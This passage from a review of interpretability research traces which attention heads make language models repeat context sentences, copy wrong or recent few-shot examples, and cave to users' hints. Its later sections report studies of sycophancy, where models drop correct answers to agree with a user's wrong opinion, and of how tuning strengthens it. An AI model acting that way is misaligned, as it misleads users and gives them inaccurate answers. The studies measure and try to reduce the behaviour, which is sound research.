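Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model also becomes more likely to repeat a whole sentence. They might put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and then measure how likely the model is to give the sentence about Paris as its reply. For a context sentence c with n tokens and a question q, their measure is:

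E = (1/n) Σᵢ [log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁)]

This is the average rise in log-probability per token when the sentence is in the prompt. A value of 2.02 means tokens become about 7.5 times as likely on average (geometric mean). The measure probably includes a good deal of literal induction, because by the time the model scores "France", the reply already contains "Paris is part of", which exactly matches the earlier copy.

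Liu and Chu searched for heads in six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 LRE relations, then built a shared set from the heads that at least eight masks switched off. This set contained 2% to 4% of each model's heads. The random sets in the table are the same size as the shared set, and all figures are averages over the six models.

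| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy with a distracting sentence | Accuracy with no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Random | 2.01 | −1.8 points | −4.1 points |
| The relation's own | 0.05 | +1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Shared | 1.11 | +3.8 points | −2.3 points |

Turning off random heads left entrainment almost unchanged, so the drop to 1.11 is not a side effect of general damage to the model. Turning off the shared heads raised accuracy with a distracting sentence by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of the six models. It also lowered accuracy on questions with no context by 2.3 points, mostly in the base models.

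Accuracy improved only modestly, though. The distracting sentence had lowered it by 16.8 points on average, and switching off the shared heads recovered less than a quarter of that. Switching off each relation's own heads removed nearly all of the entrainment but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. These larger interventions may have corrected some answers and made others wrong, which would fit the 6.8-point drop they caused without any context. Alternatively, or in addition, the tendency to repeat the sentence may never have been the main reason for the wrong answers.

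The base version of Gemma-2-9B is the clearest example of why the average can mislead. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 7.8% when the distracting sentence was present. Switching off the shared heads raised it to 9.3%, but switching off random heads raised it to 10.4%. Without context, switching off the shared heads lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random heads. The intervention did reduce entrainment in Gemma, but there is no sign that it helped the model answer questions.

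### Whether each relation has its own heads

Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads separately for each relation and found a different set each time, so they concluded that the heads are specific to a relation. They took this as evidence against earlier work that sorted heads into fixed "context heads" and "memory heads". If they are right, a developer trying to suppress entrainment would need a different intervention for each kind of question.

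The different lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search doesn't return the same list twice even for one relation. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search for capital cities five times, it selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two runs had only 32% to 55% of their combined heads in common. That is far above the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but it leaves plenty of room for two relations to use the same heads and still produce different lists. (Niu and colleagues suggest that backup heads may explain the variation.)

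A better test is to find heads on one relation and switch them off on another. Niu and colleagues also did this, with mixed results. On questions about which continent a landmark is on, switching off the heads found on capital cities raised the gap between the correct answer and the context's word from 2.51 to 8.14, nearly as much as switching off the heads found on the landmark questions (9.14). On questions about company headquarters, switching off the capital-city heads raised the gap only from 3.94 to 6.81, compared with 14.68 for the heads found on those questions.

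In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) ran this test on a larger scale, with 19 relation types in four families: associations (such as country and capital), attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. A typical prompt was "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in which "Tokyo" competes with "Beijing". They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads using prompts from one relation type at a time, then from one family at a time, and then from a balanced mixture of all the types. Each time, they kept the 80 highest-scoring heads, about 8% of the heads in the model.

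To compare the sets, they used the margin M = logit(correct answer) − logit(context's word), which is the earlier d with its sign reversed. The normalised recovery is:

R = (M_off − M_distracted) / (M_clean − M_distracted)

Here M_clean is the intact model's margin without the distracting sentence, M_distracted is its margin with the sentence, and M_off is the margin with the sentence present and the heads off. An R of 0 means switching off the heads didn't help, and an R of 1 means it restored the margin to M_clean. Zheng and Shi included only cases where the model preferred the correct answer on the clean prompt and the sentence lowered the margin by at least 0.5, which left 1,722 of 2,280 cases.

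| Set of 80 heads | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| Shared, found on a mixture of all types | 1.46 |
| Found on the type being tested | 1.40 |
| Found on the type's family | 1.31 |
| Rarely found in searches on single types | 0.08 |
| Random | −0.09 |
| Random, from the same layers | −0.32 |

The shared set did slightly better than sets tailored to each relation type, which would be very surprising if each type had its own separate heads. A set found on a single type also contained, on average, 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi point out that 75 of the 80 shared heads appear in at least one of the 19 type-specific sets, but this is weaker evidence, since about 63 would do so by chance.

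The heads are still partly specific to the relation type. Heads found on one relation type raised the margin by 4.72 when tested on the same type, by 3.16 on other types in the family, and by 2.80 on types from other families, so more than half of the effect carries over to unrelated relations. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Zheng and Shi's position in this dispute is better supported, since most of the effect comes from heads that many relations share, with smaller contributions from heads that matter mainly for one family or type.

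### Why recovery can exceed 1

A recovery of 1.46 means that the intervention overshot. Suppose the margin between "Beijing" and "Tokyo" is 6 on the clean prompt and falls to 2 when the sentence about Japan comes first. A recovery of 1 would bring the margin back to 6, while 1.46 would bring it to about 7.8, so the model would favour "Beijing" over "Tokyo" by more than if the prompt had never mentioned Tokyo.

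This happens because the search has no target to stop at. Its loss keeps rewarding a wider margin, even after the margin has passed its clean value. The heads for capital cities that Niu and colleagues found overshot in the same way: the margin was 10.76 without context, 7.69 with a distracting sentence and 13.20 with the heads off, which is a recovery of 1.8. Switching them off also widened the margin when there was no context at all, from 10.76 to 11.62, so these heads must do something besides respond to the distracting sentence. (Liu and Chu's loss largely stops pushing once the model prefers its own answer to the context sentence.)

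Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler intervention on 100 cases, replacing the shared heads' final-token outputs with those from the clean prompt instead of zeroing the heads. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads. The 60% figure is more informative than the 146% about how much of the distraction passes through the shared heads, although it leaves out anything the heads do at earlier tokens.

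### What switching off the shared heads costs

Zheng and Shi tested the heads on LRE questions with no distracting sentence. The intact model ranked the correct answer among its top three predictions 82.9% of the time. This figure was 84.1% with the shared heads switched off, but averaged 78.5% with type-specific sets switched off. Switching off the set for capital cities lowered it to 72.3%. With those heads off, top-three accuracy at naming the constellation a star belongs to fell from 85.6% to 41.7%.

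Their explanation is that a search on a single relation picks up some heads the model needs for recalling facts, as well as heads that copy. A search on a mixture of relations favours heads whose removal helps across many of them, which filters out some of the heads needed for recall. This is a practical reason to search on varied prompts, even if a narrower set would suppress entrainment almost as well.

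The tests on useful context were less reassuring. With the shared heads off, the model still had the right answer among its top ten on every spelling and translation question, but these tasks were too easy to reveal much. On 272 harder prompts, where the model had to learn artificial pairings from examples, its top answer was right 31.6% of the time with the heads on or off. However, the share of prompts with the right answer in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0% when the heads were off. The largest losses came when the labels were made-up words, which the model can't recall from training and has to take from the prompt. The shared heads therefore probably do some useful copying, as we would expect if copying helped the model predict ordinary text.

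### Distraction that repetition does not explain

An irrelevant sentence promotes its own words, but in Llama-3.1-8B it also lowered the average logit of the correct answer from 16.68 to 15.45. Promoting "Ottawa" can't explain this drop, because raising one word's logit lowers the probabilities of the other words without changing their logits.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for heads that might be responsible. They gave a head a high score if it attended to the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the correct answer's logit than it did without that text. They call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads. These heads contributed less mainly because they added less from the question itself, while the irrelevant text supplied almost nothing that counted directly against the correct answer.

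None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This isn't strong evidence that the two groups are separate, since 20 heads picked at random would also miss all 36 about half the time. Their positions are stronger evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

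Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten of these heads in each model from attending to the added text when producing the answer. Across four models and four tasks, including mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence and questions about medical abstracts, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost when the text was added. Liu and Chu recovered a much smaller share by switching off shared entrainment heads, but the tasks and distractions differ too much for a direct comparison. Kukreja and colleagues' method requires someone to mark the irrelevant text. When a prompt contained both a useful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking the heads' attention to both made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models tested.

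Distraction can also come from too little attention to the relevant passage. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. Increasing 20 selected heads' attention to that document raised accuracy from 59% to 92%, while the same change to 20 random heads had almost no effect.

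## Heads that copy wrong or recent examples

A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples before the question, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" followed by a new review. The model should copy from these examples, but copying becomes a fault when the examples are wrong, or when the model relies more on the last examples than on equally good earlier ones. Researchers have found heads that contribute to each error, but removing them usually helps less than one would expect from the headline figures. One group of heads protects against the second error.

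### False induction heads

An early search for such heads used GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model from 2021. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave the model up to 40 labelled examples from each of 14 text-classification datasets. The labels were all correct in one version and consistently swapped in the other, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa. Accuracy averaged 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. On datasets with more than two labels, the model chose the swapped label more often as the number of wrong examples grew, so it was copying rather than just making more mistakes.

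To see where the copying happened, the researchers converted the running total at each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples until about layer 13, then diverged. Switching off all the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.6%, while switching off the MLPs in the same layers left it at 38.0%. This suggested that the late heads were responsible for the copying in GPT-J, but switching off the late heads in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, didn't help.

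Halawi and colleagues suspected a variant of the induction head. Suppose the prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport" and then asks about "beet". A false induction head would attend to the labels of the other vegetables and raise the probability of "sport". They scored each head by how selectively it attended to such labels:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

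Zeroing the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads closed, on average, 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones, while zeroing five random heads made little difference. The heads were chosen on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, so the 14 real datasets were a held-out test. On the toy dataset, the five heads also raised the logit of the swapped label by 6.5 more than that of the correct label, compared with −0.04 for random sets of heads.

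Accuracy after correct examples fell by only 1.3 points on average, but by 9.2 points on one dataset. A loss like that also narrows the gap, so part of the narrowing on such datasets is not an improvement. The benefit was also smaller when only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to what a careless annotator would produce. Removing the heads then closed 15% of the gap.

The average harm may be small partly because models learn tasks from examples mainly through other heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task. In the 12 models they studied, few-shot performance depended mostly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger ones.

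The bigger difficulty is deciding whether the model made a mistake at all. If every example breaks the usual rule in the same way, the prompt may be defining a new task. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-9B sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for 3+3. After 16 examples, the model added the extra 1 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six heads with the outputs from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The change would fix the model's answers if the examples were errors, but it would stop the model from following an unusual rule that the user wanted to teach it.

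### One wrong example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* avoids this ambiguity by making only one example wrong. In one of its tasks, a question mark hides an arithmetic operator:

- 8 ? 6 = 14
- 3 ? 5 = 8
- 7 ? 2 = 5
- 9 ? 4 = 13
- 6 ? 3 = ?

In the operator task, three examples point to addition and one to subtraction, so the model should answer 9. The other task uses invented words for colours and objects. Across both tasks and four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one on the operator task, Qwen3-4B used that example's rule 81% of the time. The damage also depended on the wrong example's position, even though every example carried the same amount of information.

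The study then looked for two kinds of head. Vulnerability heads attend strongly to an example and change their output a lot when that example becomes wrong. For the example at position p, the score is:

V = Aₚ × ‖o_wrong − o_clean‖ / ‖o_clean‖

Aₚ is the average attention weight from a token near the end of the prompt to the example's tokens, and o is the head's output at that token. The highest scores were in early and middle layers. A high score doesn't show that a head is faulty, since the output of a head that processed every example accurately would also change when an example changed.

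Susceptible heads contribute less to the right rule, relative to the wrong one, once the wrong example is present. If c is a head's direct contribution to a rule's logit, the score is:

U = (c_right − c_wrong) with all examples correct − (c_right − c_wrong) with one example wrong

These heads were mostly in late layers. Zeroing in on either group therefore requires an ablation to show that it matters, and the study ran one on the operator task. With one wrong example in the prompt and ten heads removed, accuracy changed as follows:

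| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +8.2% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6% | +1.9% | −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +8.2% | +1.3% | −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0% | +1.4% | −4.9% |

These are relative changes, so a 10% gain would raise 60% accuracy to 66%. Removing five or eight heads gave the two best results: 11.1% for vulnerability heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 10.3% for susceptible heads in Qwen3-0.6B. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was at most 4.6% in any setting. The contrast with random heads is good evidence that the located heads are involved in the error, but the practical benefit in these two models is small. The study also doesn't report accuracy on all-correct prompts with these heads removed, so it's unknown how much removing them hurts performance there.

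Removing 5 to 10 vulnerability heads also made the accuracy loss more even across positions. The variance of the loss between positions fell by 12% to 23% in the four models, or 6% to 12% in standard deviation. Some of this drop could come from the loss shrinking proportionally at every position. A 10% smaller loss at each position would cut the variance by 19% but leave the worst position just as bad relative to the others. The study doesn't report how removing random heads affects this variance.

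### Whether activation patching misleads here

The study ranked susceptible heads by their direct contributions instead of using activation patching, on the grounds that patching would identify the wrong heads. For example, an early head might pick up subtraction from the third example, and a late head might fail to discount it. If a researcher replaces the early head's output with its output from the all-correct prompt, subtraction never reaches the late head. The model then answers correctly, and the early head appears to be responsible for weighing the two rules, although the patch has removed the need to weigh them.

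This is a fair objection to inferring a head's role from a single patch. But the early head did help cause the error, so it is a false positive only if the researcher is looking for heads that weigh conflicting rules. The study contains an argument for the objection but not the patching experiment itself, so we don't know how many heads patching would have misclassified.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction and hold later components fixed, as Gao and Gao (2026) did in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They studied three open models of three to four billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar". In one experiment on Qwen3-4B, they replaced the sentence in one of six examples with a sentence of the opposite class, which made its label wrong. This lowered the margin between the right label and the other one by 1.80 nats. (A nat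 is a unit of log-probability, and one nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.)

Gao and Gao then ran the all-correct prompt but inserted the outputs of 20 "reader" heads from the prompt with the wrong label. Reader heads attend to the labels of examples that resemble the question. The margin fell by 1.08 nats, so about 60% of the damage could pass through these heads. When they also held the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, the margin fell by 0.39 nats. About a third of the readers' effect therefore went straight to the output, and the rest depended on later components. The experiment separates these stages, but it doesn't show a conflict being removed, because the all-correct prompt had none.

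Direct contributions can also mislead, because they attribute the effect to whichever component writes the answer last. When Gao and Gao changed the class of the question, the margin in Qwen3-4B shifted by 1.33 nats. Patching the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 1.10 nats of this shift, but those layers' direct contributions changed by only 0.36 nats, so a ranking by direct contribution would have badly underrated them. Such a ranking can also overrate a late head that only passes on bad information. In the conflict study, removing vulnerability heads lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads. Patching with later components held fixed is therefore a better test of what each stage does, although direct contributions take less compute to calculate for every head.

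### Nearness to the end of the prompt

The order of examples in a prompt can change the model's answer even when every example is correct. *Order Matters* (2025) found that choosing different examples affected performance only about 14% more than reordering the same ones. Recency bias is common but not universal. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites previous work in which ChatGPT mostly favoured labels listed earlier.

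Recency is easy to confuse with contextual entrainment, which requires only that a word be present. Reordering the examples separates the two, because every label still appears the same number of times. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) gave Llama-7B and GPT-J prompts with two examples labelled "foo" and two labelled "bar". Removing one "foo" example reduced the total attention on "foo" and increased it on "bar". Moving both "foo" examples further from the question had the same effect.

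They measured this attention in 12 "in-context heads" per model, six for each label. In Llama-7B, switching off the six "foo" heads cut accuracy from 86% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, but raised it from 89% to 99% when "bar" was correct. These heads push the model toward a particular label and attend more to copies of it near the end of the prompt.

Yu and Ananiadou attributed this to the positional information that enters a head's queries and keys. They reduced this positional term in the 12 heads, recomputed the heads' outputs, and tested four orders of the examples. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders fell by 23.4% in Llama and 10.6% in GPT-J. Most of the sensitivity to order remained, and the standard deviation still averaged about 24 percentage points in Llama and 34 in GPT-J. The heads' attention became much more even, and its spread fell by about 40% in both models,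 so uneven attention in these heads can't be the whole cause. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that earlier layers have already mixed more information from nearby examples into the final token, but they did not test a correction in those layers.

### Heads that counteract recency

Gao and Gao found a similar bias in the reader heads of Qwen3-4B. With twelve examples in the prompt, these heads' attention scores rose by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first example to the last. All else being equal, the last example would get about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. But 24 other heads, which they call brakes, offset this bias by lowering the score of whichever label came last. Reordering the examples did not change the average margin, but it changed the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

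Removing the brakes raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads from the same layers, but without them the model favoured whichever label came last. An automatic search that rewards a larger average margin could therefore select these heads for removal and make the model more dependent on recent text. To catch this, a search for over-attention heads needs to test several orders of the same examples.

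In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head that Gao and Gao tested changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

Recency also affects attention less when some examples are more informative than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied function-vector heads in Gemma-2-2B. With three ordinary examples, recency largely explained where these heads attended. With ten, information passing between the examples shifted attention back towards the earlier ones. When the researchers mixed in ambiguous examples, which fitted more than one rule, the heads attended more to the examples that showed which rule applied. Replacing the keys of the ambiguous examples with keys from clear ones removed this preference, and attention again depended mostly on position.

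## Heads that follow a user's hint towards a wrong answer

A prompt can suggest a wrong answer through a mislabeled example or, more directly, through a user saying "I think the answer is B". Models often then switch to B, even on questions they answered correctly without the hint. Gupta and colleagues traced this mistake to a few attention heads and found that several other kinds of hint work largely through the same heads. These heads exist before a model is trained to act as an assistant.

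### Cues and caving

A cue is text that points to one answer without giving real evidence for it. Gupta and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks and added one of four cues towards a wrong option, here B:

| Cue | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user's opinion that the answer is B |
| Prior commitment | A fake earlier reply in which the model chose B |
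| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about option B |
| Wrong few-shot example | The same question earlier in the prompt, with B marked as correct |

The suggested answer is a test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and switches to the cued option with it. Among questions that tuned models answered correctly without a cue, they caved on 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the cue. To capture smaller shifts as well, Gupta and colleagues measured susceptibility:

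s = P(B | question with cue) − P(B | question alone)

If a cue raises the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.40 while the right answer remains the most likely at 0.55, s is 0.30, but the model has not switched its answer to B.

The cue doesn't have to sound convincing. One version began "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" and then named an option. Gemma-2-2b chose that option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a cue.

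### The same heads for four kinds of cue

To find the heads, Gupta and colleagues patched each head at the last prompt token, using its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many switched answers each one corrected alone, then patched the top heads together on other switched answers, pooled over the four cues. (In Llama, two in ten of these test cases had also helped to choose the heads.)

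| Model | Heads patched | Switched answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 69% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8 | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 16 | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%. The effect is clearly more spread out in Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest of these models.

A set of eight heads could contain two for each cue, so the pooled figures don't prove that the cues share heads. A better test is to choose the heads using three cues and patch them on the fourth. This corrected 81% to 98% of the switched answers in Llama and 60% to 75% in Gemma-2-9B, so most of the effect comes from shared heads.

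The heads also seem to help the models answer questions when there is no cue. In OLMo-2-7B, replacing the output of L18H19 with its average lowered caving from 58% to 48%, but it also lowered accuracy without any cue from 100% to 83%. In the four other models tested this way, removing the best single head reduced caving by at most one percentage point more than removing a random head. Patching works much better than removal here because it undoes only what the cue changed.

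The same heads matter much less outside multiple choice. When the user stated a wrong belief before an open trivia question, patching these heads corrected 15.6% of the switched answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it corrected only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set.

### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues call the heads described earlier, which usually attend most strongly to the letter of the cued option, "readers". A head is a "writer" if patching it corrects many answers but it usually attends most strongly to something else. There is only weak evidence that, as the names suggest, readers pick up the cue and writers turn it into an answer.

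The heads that attend most strongly to the cued letter, the readers, are often not the most influential. Among the readers identified in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, only one (L18H28 in Llama) was among its model's eight most influential heads. In another experiment, a user challenged answers that Llama had got right. Patching two writers reversed 46% of the cases in which the model gave up its answer, while patching three readers reversed none.

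A path test in Gemma-2-2b did connect the two groups. Patching three early readers corrected 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the researchers held three writers at their original outputs. The readers' effect therefore passes through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same layers corrected 10 answers, or 3 with the writers held, so the writers seem to pass on the effects of many earlier heads and not the readers' in particular.

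The distinction may also depend on which token the researchers count. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) put a passage arguing for a wrong option before the answer choices. The most influential head in Llama-3-8B was L17H24, which has the same layer and head number as the strongest writer in Llama-3.1-8B. This head copies whichever option it attends to. Replacing only its attention weights with those from a neutral prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they replaced its whole output.

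So this head makes mistakes mainly because it attends to the wrong option. Sun and colleagues could redirect it by changing the token at the end of an option, often a line break. Gupta and colleagues counted only attention to the option's letter, so they would not classify a head as a reader if it read the cued option at its final line break instead.

### How the hint reaches these heads

The weights of L17H24 are fixed, so a persuasive passage can redirect the head's attention only by changing its input. Sun and colleagues found that one direction in the vectors of the option tokens largely determines where the head attends. When they increased the component along this direction for one option, the model chose that option more often. Heads several layers earlier attend to keywords in the persuasive passage and alter this component. When the researchers patched those earlier layers but kept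 the later heads' attention fixed, the answers changed much less.

This route only works if the persuasive text comes before the options, because a token can't receive information from later ones. A hint placed after the options needs another route, and Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found one that ends at the last prompt token. They compared three versions of each question:

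- a plain version, which the model answers correctly
- a version with the user's wrong opinion, which the model adopts
- a version with no opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one have swapped letters

The last version is a useful control because the model's answer letter changes there too, but for a good reason. Heads that matter in both altered versions help to select an answer in general, while those that matter only when there is an opinion are candidates for carrying that opinion.

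In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general answer heads sit in layer 17 and above, but the user's opinion affects the last token from around layer 12. On questions where the opinion had changed the model's answer, patching four early "opinion heads" cut the share of answers that followed the opinion from 100% to 13.5%. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy on these questions by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the same questions without the opinion by at most 6. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion's effect was spread across more heads.

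Unlike entrainment heads, opinion heads do more than repeat a word. In one test, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" without naming it. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named a letter. None of the ten original heads passed both standard tests for an induction head.

Chen and colleagues also moved the heads' outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. An opinion head's output raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as an answer head's output did. This suggests that opinion heads mostly carry a pointer to whichever answer the user prefers, which has little effect in a prompt where that answer doesn't appear.

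Eight of the top ten early heads were also the same for open trivia questions. Gupta and colleagues got weak free-form results, but they patched different heads. The heads that carry an opinion could be much the same in both formats even if the heads that pick a lettered option are specific to multiple choice.

The overlap fell to four of the top ten heads when the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer. Several of the other six carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

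### What assistant training adds

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, because people can rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. To test whether this explains caving, Gupta and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to continue text. The result depended heavily on the prompt's format. In chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, Llama-3.1-8B caved on 0% of matched questions before tuning and 48% after. In plain text, caving fell from 75% to 58% after tuning.

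The plain-text comparison is fairer because both versions can handle plain text, while the base model rarely answers correctly in chat format. In plain text, tuning significantly lowered caving in four of six models. It raised caving in OLMo-2-7B from 33% to 43%, but the increase was not significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the letter probabilities.

*No Matter Who You Are* (2026) reports that tuned models are significantly more sycophantic than base models. It measures sycophancy as validating the user, being indirect and accepting the user's framing, so tuning could increase these behaviours without making a model more likely to abandon a correct fact.

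Chen and colleagues found that the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share seven of their ten strongest opinion heads. The tuned model's ten strongest had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The general answer heads hardly changed (0.117 before tuning and 0.118 after). Tuning therefore seems to strengthen a mechanism for opinions that the base model already has.

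An experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. They copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into a tuned version of Llama, and caving stayed at 81% to 82%, compared with 80% before. This shows that the changed behaviour isn't stored in those weights. But the copied heads still received their inputs from tuned layers, so tuning could have built other parts of the route.

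A base model needs very little tuning to start following a user's hint to a wrong answer in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. On questions where Llama's official tuned version follows the hint to a wrong answer, these models chose the cued option 86% to 94% of the time. A model tuned on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. Patching eight heads found in the official version corrected 54% to 73% of the switched answers in the newly tuned models, so the short training mostly brought existing heads into use. Even training on 200 coding examples raised the rate of following the hint to between 81% and 91%.

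Those questions favour high rates because the researchers selected ones that had led to caving. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, 200 examples still raised susceptibility from 0.06, the base model's rate in chat format, to 0.47, the same as the fully tuned model's.

Some of the effect appears with no training at all. With eight ordinary dialogue turns in front of the question, the base model caved on 19 of 41 test items. With the same text but no chat roles, it caved on none. (The 41 items came from only 11 questions, and Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.)

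Preference training can still add to the problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model's sycophancy rate after such training correlated strongly with the ratio of the sycophancy rates of the two teacher models that supplied the preference data.

### The last stage of training

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are useful for studying this question because their developers published the models after each stage of training. The models are trained first on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse replies (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally by reinforcement learning (RL) with answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared the DPO and RL checkpoints in 13 tests on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Susceptibility was higher after RL in 12 tests, and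 11 of these increases were significant after correction for multiple testing.

The increases were modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model. Its RL stage changed its weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's did, so it provides little evidence about RL in large models. Other training choices can matter more. Meta's own tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.15 to 0.16 less susceptible than the final Tulu model built on the same base.

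To find out where the change happens, the researchers ran one checkpoint with the other checkpoint's attention weights in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer that contains a reader. Everything else stayed the same. They measured how far this moved the model towards the checkpoint that supplied the attention weights, called the donor:

M = (s_swapped − s_own) / (s_donor − s_own)

An M of 0 means the swap did nothing, and an M of 1 means the model became as susceptible as the donor. For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, in both directions. In Tulu the swap involved layers 10 to 15, which fits well with Chen and colleagues' finding that opinions start to affect the last token around layer 12 in another model tuned from the same base.

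Gupta and colleagues set pass-or-fail rules for many of their tests in advance, and their results failed thirteen of them. One rule required the swap to move susceptibility more than twice as far as the strongest control. The swap failed this test in Tulu because two random sets of layers moved susceptibility 63% to 74% of the way. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each model that excluded layer 17, the readers and the middle layers, and none moved susceptibility even 30% of the way. This supports the claim that the change is concentrated in a few layers, although the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing results on the same questions.

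Another result is stronger evidence against the idea that readers control caving. The researchers scaled the readers' attention to the cue until it matched the other checkpoint's. In OLMo, this moved susceptibility 36% to 37% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, and in Tulu it didn't move susceptibility towards that level at all. Scaling attention in the six middle layers moved it 75% to 99% of the way. An intervention on only the heads that attend most strongly to the cue would therefore miss most of the effect.

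### What is lost when a model ignores hints

The simplest remedy is to scale down attention to the cue in every layer. Gupta and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-2b with the cue "I think the answer is X", multiplying the cue's attention by 0.1 before renormalising:

| Cue | Measure | Normal attention | Attention × 0.1 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Share choosing the cued option | 84% | 31% | 14% (no cue) |
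| Correct | Accuracy | 98% | 67% | 57% (cue blocked) |

In Gemma, the scaling removed about three quarters of both the caving that wrong cues had added and the accuracy that correct cues had added. In Llama-3.1-8B it removed 85% of the added caving and 60% of the added accuracy, which is a better trade, but the Llama test used only 40 questions for each kind of cue. The cue is worded the same way whether it is right or wrong, so scaling attention to it can't separate the two cases. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users are right about things the model doesn't know.

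More selective methods try to separate a user's opinion from evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model quote the parts of the prompt that express user pressure and the parts that supply information, then reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the information. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of following a wrong opinion fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, and the rate of following supplied information rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to random tokens made both rates worse.

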